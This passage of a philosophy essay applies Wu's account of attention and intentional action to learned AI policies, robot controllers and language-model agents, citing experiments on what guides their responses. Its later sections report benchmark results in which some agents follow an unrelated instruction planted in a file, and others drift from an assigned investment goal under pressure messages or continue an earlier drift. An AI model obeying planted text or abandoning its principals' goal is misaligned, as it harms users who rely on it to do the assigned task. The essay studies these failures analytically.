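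These results suggest that unconscious signals can affect fairly sophisticated kinds of control, but they don't show that someone can form an intention unconsciously. The participants in the no-go experiment already knew what the signal meant and had presumably decided to obey it. In Wu's terms, the hidden signal may have acted as an input to a plan they already had, or as a bias that competed with their intention to respond.

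Working memory is also relevant, because Wu thinks that an intention is a kind of memory. Suppose a participant is shown a line so briefly that she reports seeing nothing, but a few seconds later she guesses its tilt better than chance. She might have kept the line in memory unconsciously, or she might have guessed its tilt immediately and consciously remembered her guess. An experiment has to rule out the second explanation to support unconscious working memory. Even then, remembering how a line tilted isn't the same as keeping track of what one means to do.

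Experiments with hidden signals also face the problem that Phillips raised about blindsight. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that several earlier findings of unconscious perception failed to replicate when researchers used measures that allow for partial awareness. Foley and Kentridge describe work by Tarryn Balsdon, Frances Heeks and Paul Azzopardi in which apparent gaps between performance and awareness in people without brain damage disappeared once the measures were free of bias. They also describe experiments by Norman and colleagues that did find such a gap. Those experiments hid the stimulus differently and looked for indirect effects on what participants did next. All these studies are about perception, not task sets, but if participants faintly saw a no-go signal, its effect on them would be poor evidence of unconscious control.

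Even on the most favorable reading, this research doesn't test the Total Thesis. GY consciously understood that he was supposed to report a target, and he had to know what the symbols meant to use them as cues. D.F. understood the request to post something through the slot. The illusion participants knew which disk to grasp and consciously saw that it was there. In each case, a conscious person took on a task, and something they may not have experienced helped them carry it out. Testing action wholly without consciousness would require someone whose intention and understanding of the task were unconscious too.

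Wu limits his theses to mundane actions partly to leave room for sleepwalking, which might come closer to selecting a target without experiencing it. But a sleepwalker who reports no experience afterward may have had one and forgotten it. Researchers would also have to show that an intention, and not just habit, led her to open a door, for example.

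## Which parts of the account can be found in a learned AI policy?

In the experiments on unseen targets, a conscious person always accepted the task before responding. An AI system can have a task too, and researchers can change one part of the system and run it again, which they can't do with GY. This makes trained systems a good place to look for the parts of Wu's account: inputs, responses, something that favors one link between an input and a response, and guidance. Finding all of these wouldn't show that the system acts, because Wu also requires a subject who perceives and intends.

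A *policy* is a function from what a system receives to probabilities over what it does next. Researchers write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* given situation *s*. In a *learned policy*, training sets the function's many adjustable numbers, called weights. Reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a reward become more likely. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), also receives a goal *g*, so different goals can lead to different actions in the same situation.

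### Four systems

Wu's gum-ball machine has one response for each size of ball, and its responses can't be changed without rebuilding it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe single nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches in much the same way. Each can only start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, so it has very little agency.

A fixed policy, meaning one that receives no goal and has stopped learning, can be far more complicated. A network that plays the video game Pong receives an image of the screen and gives a probability for each joystick movement. It responds differently to thousands of images. But whatever makes it play to win is in its weights, and nobody can ask it to lose on purpose or to keep a rally going. If it has a bias in Wu's sense, it is a standing bias, more like a habit than an intention.

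A goal-conditioned policy can switch goals without retraining. A robot might receive a camera image with the instruction "pick up the tomato sauce", and then the same image with "pick up the milk". The instruction plays the role of an intention in Wu's account, since it is temporary and is supposed to favor some links over others.

A language model is also a policy, whose actions are pieces of text. Barandiaran and Almendros explain in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that it continues a prompt with the text its training data would lead one to expect. Developers make it an agent by adding software that carries out the commands in its output and puts the results in its *context*, the text it receives at the next step. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of such agents, while the agents form their own sub-goals. Forming sub-goals looks a bit like the tea maker's progress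 from intending to use a clean mug to intending to use the blue one.

| System | What it receives | What favors one response | How the favored response can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum-ball machine | A ball | The size of its openings | Someone rebuilds it |
| Fixed policy | A situation | Its weights | Someone retrains it |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A situation and a goal | Its weights and the goal | Someone gives it another goal |
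| Language-model agent | A task and everything since | Its weights and the whole context | Someone gives it another task, or it comes across other text |

The language-model agent has an unusual weakness because it receives both its task and its distractions as text in one context. A sentence in a file can therefore work like a new instruction.

### The two balls as a policy

The kicker with two balls and two legs makes a small goal-conditioned policy. Suppose the goal is "football", and the network gives the four kicks scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. A standard calculation called *softmax* turns scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

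π(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(score of *a*) / sum of exp(score) over all four kicks.

Here the four results are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. If the goal changes to "basketball", the other ball gets the high scores.

| Kick | Probability with goal "football" | Probability with goal "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| Football, left leg | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Football, right leg | 0.22 | 0.08 |
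| Basketball, left leg | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Basketball, right leg | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The goal does only part of what Wu wants from a bias. It gives one kick priority without making the others impossible, but if the system draws its action at random from these probabilities, it will kick the wrong ball about 17 times in 100. Only the random draw explains those errors, whereas a person who kicks the wrong ball out of habit has a competing bias. Designers can remove the randomness by making the system always take the highest-scoring action. The other three kicks remain available in the looser sense, because the same system would perform one of them if it had a different goal.

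The table also leaves out the inputs. Suppose that throughout training the football lay in one spot and the basketball in another. The network could then learn to swing its left leg at the first spot whenever the goal is "football", and it would produce exactly the probabilities in the table even with its camera covered. The goal would determine the response, but on Wu's account the response would lack a guiding input, because nothing the system receives about the football would inform where its foot goes.

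### Moving the ignored ball

We can test what guides the kick by keeping the goal at "football" and moving one ball at a time. If the system has selected the football, the kick should change when we move the football but not when we move the basketball, as long as the basketball stays out of the way. The results should be reversed when the goal is "basketball".

Both moves are necessary. Suppose a network aims its kick at a mixture of the two positions:

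aim = *w* × (football's position) + (1 − *w*) × (basketball's position).

If *w* is 1, only the football guides the kick. If *w* is 0.9, moving the basketball 50 cm to the left shifts the kick 5 cm to the left, so the supposedly ignored ball still guides the foot a little. The basketball doesn't affect the network that memorized a spot, so that network passes this half of the test. It fails the other half because its foot still goes to the old spot when we move the football.

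Researchers have run a version of this test with Pong. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained networks learn to use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on the ordinary game and, without changing how the ball behaved, altered the game's memory so that the opponent stayed still while the ball traveled toward the network's side.

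The six networks had trained with different algorithms. When the opponent stood still, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's fell from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. Three other networks did about as badly, but IMPALA's score dropped only from 9 to 6. People who had practiced the ordinary game improved when the opponent stood still.

The change made the game no harder for people, so the networks' failures can't be due to greater difficulty. The unfamiliar scene could still have contributed, because a network can fail simply when a scene is unlike anything in its training. The earlier paper *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar result for a network that easily beat its opponent but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

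In Wu's terms, these networks probably have an input that guides their response, but not the one their trainers intended. DQN positions its paddle using the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. Its wins at Pong didn't reveal this, because during training, following either one almost always led to the same moves.

Some robot policies are more like the network that memorized a spot. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers took the bottle away, the arm still reached to where it usually stood and closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the arm made almost the same movement. Something in the scene seems to have triggered the reach, but the bottle can't have guided it.

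### Why attention weights don't answer the question

It might seem easier to look inside the network and see what it attends to. Language models and many robot policies use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, and one of its basic operations has the name "attention". The network divides its input into positions, each holding a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. At each position it computes three lists of numbers, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares one position's query with every position's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

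Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. Dividing by √*d* keeps the comparisons from growing too large when the keys are long.

A policy can give the football a high weight without selecting it. Suppose the position that computes the kick gives a weight of 0.8 to the image patch with the football and 0.2 to the patch with the basketball. If the football's value has a size of 0.1 and the basketball's has a size of 2, their contributions are 0.08 and 0.4, so the basketball contributes five times as much. Later steps could also cancel either contribution before it affects the kick. Because the weights always add up to 1, some position gets weight even when no response depends on it.

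Transformer attention weights aren't necessary either. The Pong networks have none, yet IMPALA kept most of its score when the opponent's paddle stopped being informative. A network without them could pass the full two-ball test.

It is also unclear whose selection this would be. A transformer performs the operation many times, in many layers, for each output. Wu denies that a single neuron's selecting is attention, and he would presumably say the same about one of these operations, so something more would have to make the selection the whole system's.

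Combining each weight with the size of the value it multiplies improves the measure. Jiang, Cao and colleagues did this for robot policies in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). They added up each position's weighted values across all the layers, took the size of the result, and divided it by the total for all positions to get the share that the instruction contributed to the robot's movement. For the policy π0.5, that share was between 25.6 and 27.9 percent on the LIBERO set of simulated tasks and about 1.7 percent on the RoboTwin set.

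Even this measure is a poor guide to how much the instruction affects performance. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions with random sentences, π0.5's success fell from 72.8 to 48.9 percent on the standard RoboTwin tasks, but only from 92.4 to 78.6 percent on LIBERO's longest tasks. The instruction had a larger effect on RoboTwin, where its measured share was far smaller. Jiang and colleagues say that their analysis of attention doesn't establish a causal role. To find out what guides a response, we still have to change something and see whether the response changes.

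### Does the goal inside a network work like an intention?

When Wu compared intentions to the weight settings of a neural network in 2011, he was describing models of human psychology, not suggesting that trained AI systems have intentions. The comparison also fits a goal-conditioned policy badly if we apply it to the trained weights, because they stay the same when the goal changes from "football" to "basketball". The new goal changes the activity inside the network. That activity is a better candidate for an intention than the weights, which are closer to habit or the radiologist's training.

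On Wu's account, activity counts as an intention only if it represents what the system is to do and biases which link the system takes. Jiang and colleagues found activity that represented what the system was to do but only weakly biased which link it took. They kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested four policies in simulation and two of them on real robots, and recorded which object the robot went for.

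| Policy | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded on more than 98 percent of the simulated tasks and appeared to be following the instructions. In training, though, each scene usually came with the same target, so the policies could tell what to do from the scene alone.

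The networks' internal activity did contain information about the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from that activity. For π0.5 and GR00T, the probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, even though the robot reached for the old one.

This resembles the driver who means to buy milk but turns toward home. We call her wrong turn a slip because her intention usually governs where she drives. In these scenes, however, the instruction hardly ever governed which object the robot picked up, even when it picked up the right one. It seems more accurate to say that π0.5 encodes what the instruction names than that it intends to pick that object up.

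Other experiments changed a network's internal activity directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. It identified 11 channels, or parallel streams of activity, that track where the cheese is, and showed that changing a single activation could steer where the network went. This is better evidence than a probe gives, because the change affected behavior. But on Wu's account, a representation of where the cheese is corresponds to an input. Altering it is like moving the football, so the experiment tests guidance more than intention.

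*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes something closer to intention. An agent that plays a box-pushing game represents the route it is going to take, and editing these representations made it carry out worse plans than it otherwise would have. The representations are therefore a good match for the biasing role. However, the game always has the same overall goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could take on a new one.

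Language models are harder to alter in this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Their probes located the goal to within about two squares on average, even on a 15-by-15 grid. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available on the map the probes recovered. Some of its mistakes were also reasonable on that map, which suggests that it was heading for the goal using an imprecise map.

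Then Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where they had moved the goal or the agent. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places they had used for their probes had no effect, even though their probes could read the goal's location from one layer. This is compatible with Wu's account, which doesn't require an intention to have one location in the brain. But it is much easier to find a goal with a probe than to show that the goal biases anything.

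The same study also tests distraction. In some grids, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. Other grids had a key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of those trials, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on text about games, where keys usually help, was competing with the task in the prompt. If so, this is a clearer case of competing biases than the random draw in the two-ball policy, because the training would explain the detour.

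### Can language-model agents keep to a task?

In ordinary software work, an agent reads files full of instructions, only some of which it needs. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can pick out the ones they need. They took 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, removed essential information from the user's request, and put it somewhere the agent would come across it, such as a file. Alongside it they put an unrelated instruction, such as one to create an extra file. An agent that ignores everything it reads will fail the task, while one that obeys everything will also follow the unrelated instruction.

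Mavali and colleagues scored an agent by multiplying two rates. The first was how often it solved the task after seeing the information it needed, counting only tasks it could solve with the full instructions. The second was how often it did not follow the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

| Model | Used the needed information | Resisted the distractor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
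| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

This test bears directly on selection, because both inputs are in the same place and only the task distinguishes them. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to meeting Wu's intelligibility constraint, which requires that the agent's selections fit what it intends. GPT-5.5 usually did what the user wanted and then did something extra. One could defend this, since software projects often have house rules and a helpful assistant might follow one it finds in a file. In that case, GPT-5.5 had a broader task than the experimenters thought, much as Shepherd says that people with the same instructions can have different intentions. The test can't easily rule this out. But it does show that what an agent responds to depends on more than whether it can do the job, since the two models that did best on the original tasks scored very differently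 here.

Agents can also ignore useful information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions to tasks in places where agents would find them. In one set of tasks, AppWorld, agents saw documentation in over 90 percent of attempts saying that a command would return the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7 percent of attempts. Engländer and colleagues think the agents lack curiosity about things they don't expect. Training that discourages cheating might also explain some of it. Either way, a text can be in an agent's context without guiding what the agent does, just as the kicker can see the basketball without kicking it.

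An intention also has to last. In *Technical Report* (2025), language-model agents managing investments in a simulated stock market were told to pursue either profit or low emissions, while messages pressed them to do the opposite. All the agents drifted from their goal to some extent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored drift from 0 to 1, as the share of an agent's money in investments that didn't fit its goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0.

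Those 30 steps may not show a lasting intention, because an agent could get the same score by copying its own earlier choices. Menon and colleagues had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. These models were still instructed to maximize profit, but the past choices on record went against that goal. Several models that had never drifted on their own continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

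In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before answering usually switched. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well the newest ones would do. But the test can help distinguish an agent that persists because its current goal biases its choices from one that is continuing its earlier behavior, which a long run of good behavior can't do. If the current goal biases the agent's choices, changing the goal should change them. For Qwen3-235B, the record of its earlier actions seems to have mattered more.

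Interruptions can have a similar effect. *AndroidReality* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found that some correctly closed a pop-up window but then lost track of what they had been doing. They restarted the task, continued with the wrong part of it, or stopped as if they had finished. Wu would say that a person who did this had lost her intention. That description doesn't quite fit some lapses by language-model agents, because an agent's instructions can remain in its context, word for word, after they have stopped determining what it does.

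## Do learned policies act intentionally by this account, or only imitate it?

Wu does not seem to have asked in print whether an AI system can act. In the *Précis*, he says that his theory covers all forms of agency, but he describes it as explaining how "creatures with minds do things" and doesn't discuss AI. Writers on AI have made little use of the account either. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes the Many-Many Problem in its review of theories of human attention. Van Lier cites Wu in a footnote in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, where she doubts that his account gives a clear way to tell automatic features from controlled ones. Any claim that a learned policy meets Wu's conditions is therefore an inference from his account, and he might reject it.

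Her doubt is easier to answer for a simple robot than for a person. If the robot's goal is "pick up the milk", the goal represents the milk but not the path of the arm. So if something inside the robot functions as an intention, picking up the milk is a controlled feature of the action and the arm's path is an automatic one.

### What would count as imitation?

A system *imitates* intentional action if it produces the right behavior without the internal structure that Wu's account requires. For example, when the robot arm reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing, it lacked that structure, but while the bottle stood in its usual place, the reach looked just like one guided by the bottle. Imitation in this sense doesn't depend on how a system learned, since a policy that learned by copying people could acquire the right structure and one that learned from rewards could lack it.

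The organizers of a symposium on agency, IVADO (2026), asked whether good enough behavior makes an artificial system an agent, or whether we also have to examine its internal states. On Wu's account, we have to examine them. A machine with an enormous table listing the right kick for every possible camera image and goal would pass the test of moving each ball in turn, because the table covers every position. But no state of the machine would represent the football, and its goal would only be part of the address it uses to look up the kick. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine like this in 1981 to argue that behavior can't settle whether something is intelligent. Nobody could build the table, but the example gives us a reason to test a network by altering its internal activity as well as its surroundings.

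How much internal structure the account requires depends on how we read it. On a *functional reading*, an input is any state that carries information about a target and can guide a response, and an intention is any state that represents what the system is to do and biases which input-response link it takes. On a *subject reading*, inputs and intentions must also be mental states of a subject.

Wu's texts give some support to both the functional and the subject reading. His remark that attention "comes for free" when an agent with inputs, responses and biases acts sounds functional, but it describes something that is already an agent. He also calls an input a mental "taking", and he excludes the gum-ball machine because it isn't a subject. He probably means the subject reading. The functional reading is still worth testing because it is much easier to apply to a machine.

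### The case for learned policies

Suppose a network controls a two-legged robot with a football and a basketball in front of it, and its instruction is to kick the football. The robot's foot follows the football when researchers move it, but moving the basketball has no effect. Suppose the researchers also find activity inside the network that represents the goal. When they edit this activity to represent the basketball, the robot kicks the basketball, even though its instruction hasn't changed.

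On the functional reading, this robot meets Wu's conditions for intentional action. It has alternatives, since which of the four kicks it performs depends on its goal. The goal state biases it toward one kick and lasts until that kick is over, and the football's position guides its foot. The robot also satisfies the sufficient condition for control in *Experts and Deviants*, because the goal state directs the selection that couples input to response. If we would say that a person with this structure kicked the football intentionally, we need a reason to deny that the robot did.

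Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge the force of this kind of argument. They discuss *representational computationalism*, roughly the view that a mental state is any state that plays the right role in processing representations. On this view, someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference from what she represents, and a language model can draw the same inference. The model has no hands, but it could tell someone to take an umbrella or signal a car to close its window. They think this view makes it hard to deny that language models are agents. They reject the view, and they don't claim that better performance would change their minds.

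The robot is hypothetical, and it behaves better than most real policies in the experiments on goals in networks. Even so, there are at least four reasons to doubt that it acts.

### Is a policy only a complicated reflex?

Without a random draw, the robot's network always gives the same output for the same image and goal. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe a language model as rolling down a fixed, though probabilistic, path from its prompt. In a pure reflex, the stimulus determines the response, so the network might be just a very large collection of reflexes.

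The usual reply is that a person's brain may be just as deterministic as the robot's policy, so Wu has to count any alternative that an agent has the capacity to take. The robot has alternatives in that sense too.

A goal that comes from outside isn't necessarily part of the stimulus, though a critic could argue that the robot's is. A soldier who hears the order "left turn" also gets her goal from outside. Her turning isn't a reflex, because the order first becomes her intention, and she wouldn't turn if she heard the same words in a song. The robot's case depends on whether the instruction produces an internal state that then biases its response. Researchers can check this by editing the state and leaving the instruction alone.

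The objection is much stronger against a fixed policy, which receives no goal that we could change. We could retrain it to do something else, but that doesn't mean it has the alternative now, just as being able to learn Chinese doesn't mean someone can already speak it. Some fixed policies are more flexible than this suggests. For instance, the agent in the box-pushing game moved differently when researchers edited its plan.

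Randomness in a policy's outputs doesn't help show that it acts intentionally. A language model that draws its next word from a set of probabilities may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation isn't choice, because nothing in a random draw evaluates the alternatives or commits to one. Wu should agree, since a bias has to explain why the agent performed one action and not another. But the goal can shape the probabilities before the draw. In the two-ball policy, changing the goal made a different kick the most likely one. The goal explains that change even if chance determines what happens on a particular trial.

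Some philosophers would reject the comparison with a deterministic brain. As van Lier explains, Helen Steward holds that an exercise of agency never has to happen, and that agency is incompatible with universal determinism. On Steward's view, neither a deterministic robot nor a person in a deterministic world would act. Van Lier doesn't settle whether determinism is true. She draws on Edmund Husserl to propose that an agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them. She also asks whether a language model can choose not to respond. Holding still can be a response on Wu's account, so a robot that keeps its foot still because a child is standing by the ball would have this option.

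### Did training do the selecting?

Training sets a network's weights, and designers decide what the training rewards. Perhaps the selecting happened during training, and the finished network only carries out the result. Barandiaran and Almendros make a related point when they say that a language model's *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces, is completely extrinsic to its operations.

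Training shapes people too. A radiologist's eyes go to the right part of a scan because of years of practice, but she is still the one searching it. Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that an account of agency should be *origin-neutral*. Natural selection produced human agents, and we shouldn't assume that design or training couldn't produce others.

This reply works best when training has left something for the system to settle. If people ask for milk and tomato sauce equally often, training can't have settled which one a robot should fetch today. But the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested usually went for the object they had learned to associate with a scene, whatever the instruction named. The objection is correct about those policies in those scenes, because their training had in effect selected the object. To test whether training did the selecting, we can give a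 policy combinations of goal and scene that weren't in its training.

Training can also make behavior more the system's own. On Dung's account, a system is more autonomous if its behavior depends more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. However, a network with fixed weights no longer learns in this way, whereas a human chess player can learn from the game she is playing.

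Another version of the objection is that the *user* does the selecting. van Lier argues that a chatbot and its user produce a text together, with the user supervising. She draws on Sven Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency, in which a machine works under a person's authority. In Wu's terms, the user's intention would be the bias, and the chatbot would be more like the anti-lock brakes on a car. This is a good description of someone who corrects a chatbot after every paragraph, but it is less convincing for a driverless taxi. In Chai and Railton's example, the passenger names a destination, but the car must work out the route and make split-second decisions to avoid accidents. Similarly, a waiter acts intentionally when he brings what a customer ordered, because her order has become his intention. If a system's goal state keeps biasing its responses after the user has left, it doesn't matter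 that the user supplied the goal.

### Do the system's states mean anything to it?

Keshet raises a more basic problem. On Wu's account, an agent's inputs are about things, and her intention represents what she is to do. If a system's states are about things only because people interpret them that way, the system has neither inputs nor intentions in Wu's sense.

Keshet's example of *derived intentionality*, or borrowed meaning, is a thermometer that shows 22°C. We can learn the temperature from the reading, but the thermometer doesn't understand it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one has made a mistake, because her thought means something to her. Keshet calls this kind of meaning *intrinsic intentionality*.

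He uses this distinction to argue that language models aren't morally responsible for what they do. He thinks responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, which requires intrinsic intentionality and an ability to take actions as one's own. Wu's account of intentional action requires only something like intrinsic intentionality. For example, a dog can fetch a ball on purpose without being morally responsible for it.

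One of Keshet's two main reasons for denying that language models have intrinsic intentionality is that they learn to predict text, so their training rewards statistical accuracy rather than truth or understanding. But what a process rewards doesn't determine what kind of states it produces. Natural selection, for example, favored reproduction, yet it produced creatures that can think about things in the world, such as dogs.

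His other reason is that a model trained only on text can relate words to other words but not to things in the world. This is a stronger argument, though it doesn't obviously apply to robots that see objects and move them. Keshet replies that adding images hasn't helped much so far, because text tends to dominate and models describe things that aren't there. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in robot policies, where the scene usually overrode the instruction. A person who hallucinates may still have genuine thoughts about what she seems to see, so frequent errors don't show that a system represents nothing. Keshet also limits his argument to systems that learn by predicting the next piece of text and generate output by sampling, so it doesn't cover a network that learned Pong from rewards.

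The maze-solving network is a better test of borrowed meaning. Some of its activity tracks where the cheese is, and the network used that activity to find its way before researchers knew about it, so the connection with the cheese doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But that doesn't show that the activity means something *to* the network. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches on the heating, whether or not anyone looks at it. We would need to explain why the network's activity represents something and the strip's bending doesn't, or accept that both do.

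The thermostat can use the temperature for only one thing, whereas a goal-conditioned policy might use the position of the milk to pick it up, push it aside or reach around it. Wu's account leads us to look for this flexibility, but pointing to it doesn't give us a theory of meaning.

Keshet also considers *functionalism*, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. He answers that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Block's table is an example, but functionalists can agree, since most of them care about what happens between input and output. Keshet adds that no functional organization is enough without intrinsic meaning. Functionalists deny this, so his reply gives them no reason to change their minds. His objection doesn't refute the functional reading, but a defender of the subject reading can still ask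 for a theory of what makes a state mean something to the system that has it.

### Is there a subject?

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, on grounds that come from biology. They think an agent has to meet three conditions:

- *Individuality*: it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: some things are good or bad for it because of what it needs to keep going.
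- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane and the chemical machinery inside, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals bad, and it steers accordingly. A language model depends on people to keep it running, loses nothing when it fails, and responds only when someone prompts it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether the agent would be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

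Wu requires a subject with psychological states but doesn't require it to maintain itself, so a bacterium might be an agent for Barandiaran and Almendros but not for Wu. Their conditions still offer an answer to what makes something a subject, a question Wu leaves open.

Barandiaran and Almendros's biological version of the answer seems too strict for intentional action. If the kicker no longer needed food and nothing could hurt her, she could still kick a football on purpose. They can reply that people have more than biological needs, because a person is also a network of habits that she keeps up by acting on them. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper, for example, is partly maintaining herself as a philosopher. This reply is harder to dismiss. A fixed policy can't maintain or alter itself this way, because its actions don't change its weights. A language-model agent can at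 least shape its later behavior, because its outputs become part of its context. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the agent more of a source of its actions, but they say it still has no norms of its own.

What counts as the agent matters more for Wu, because he says a single neuron doesn't attend even if the person does. For a robot, the natural candidate is the whole machine that sees and moves. The agent is harder to identify with a language model, because one set of weights can work on many unrelated tasks at once. If anything there intends to fix a particular bug, it is probably the run working on that bug, together with its context and tools. A run may last only a few minutes, but Wu's account doesn't require a subject to exist for any minimum time.

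Wong (2025) complains that people who write about artificial agents usually assume that such systems can act and don't ask how that is possible. The functional reading has this weakness if we treat it as a complete account of agency, because it counts any state with the right role as an intention. We could also rule machines out too easily by defining a subject as a living thing. Either definition would assume an answer to whether machines can act instead of arguing for one.

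### Could the answer be a matter of degree?

Dung thinks we learn more by asking in what ways, and to what degree, a system is an agent. He scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. ChatGPT without tools scores low on autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy because a person has to act on what it writes. A program that plays a video game moves without prompting, but it affects only a virtual world. Chai and Railton also treat agency as having several dimensions. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is a limited kind of agent if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when it detects dust.

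Dung's first dimension includes a distinction that helps test Wu's account. In *habitual control*, a system has learned which actions tend to pay off in which situations. In *goal-directed control*, it represents the value of different outcomes and which actions lead to them, and chooses on that basis. Psychologists can separate the two with *outcome devaluation* experiments. For example, they train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less before it gets any more food from the lever, it was pressing for the food. If it keeps pressing, it was probably acting from habit.

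Dung's last dimension, intentionality, concerns acting for reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. On the account he adopts, beliefs must be separate enough from the system's goals that it can combine the same information with different goals. None of his dimensions requires consciousness by definition, though he leaves open whether some require it in fact. A robot that never reflects on its reasons could act intentionally on the functional reading of Wu's account and still score nothing for intentionality on Dung's.

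Dung's profile describes a system, whereas Wu's conditions apply to a particular action. The driver who turns toward home when she meant to buy milk would score highly on all five dimensions, but we can identify this turn as a slip only by using Wu's account, not from her profile. But a plain yes under Wu's account wouldn't distinguish a goal that nearly always governs a robot's behavior from one that governs it slightly more than half the time.

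### Verdicts for three kinds of system

| System | Does it act intentionally on the functional reading? | On the subject reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Usually not | No, if it fails the functional reading |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Yes, when its goal governs what it does | Not established |
| Language-model agent | Probably sometimes | Not established |

Most fixed policies seem to act from something like habit, if they act at all, because they have no separate state that represents what to do and could have represented something else. The subject reading adds a requirement to the functional reading, so a policy that fails the functional reading fails both. A network would have something more like an intention if it passed a test of outcome devaluation, in which we made an outcome less valuable to it without retraining it and it stopped pursuing that outcome. The box-pushing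 agent is the best existing candidate because its plan affects its moves, but it would also have to change its plan when the value of an outcome changed.

On the functional reading, a *goal-conditioned policy* acts intentionally only if it passes the kind of test that the four policies in Jiang and colleagues' study mostly failed. It should follow a new instruction in a familiar scene and adjust its movement when someone moves the target. Editing its internal goal should also redirect it. A policy that passed these tests would still not count as acting intentionally if it relied on a shortcut, such as always reaching left when it receives the word "milk".

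More success on tasks like these wouldn't settle the question on the subject reading. Evidence that a policy had something like beliefs in Dung's sense would help. If a robot recorded where the milk was while fetching the tomato sauce, and used that information later when someone asked for milk, this would show that it can store information separately from its current goal. We would still need a reason to call the information the robot's own belief. Keshet would ask for one, and so would Barandiaran and Almendros.

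The evidence about language-model agents is mixed. Some usually pick out the information their task requires and ignore unrelated instructions, which is good evidence that the task biases what they respond to. Others continue a pattern in their context after their goal has changed. The same system may also act intentionally at one step and imitate intentional action at another.

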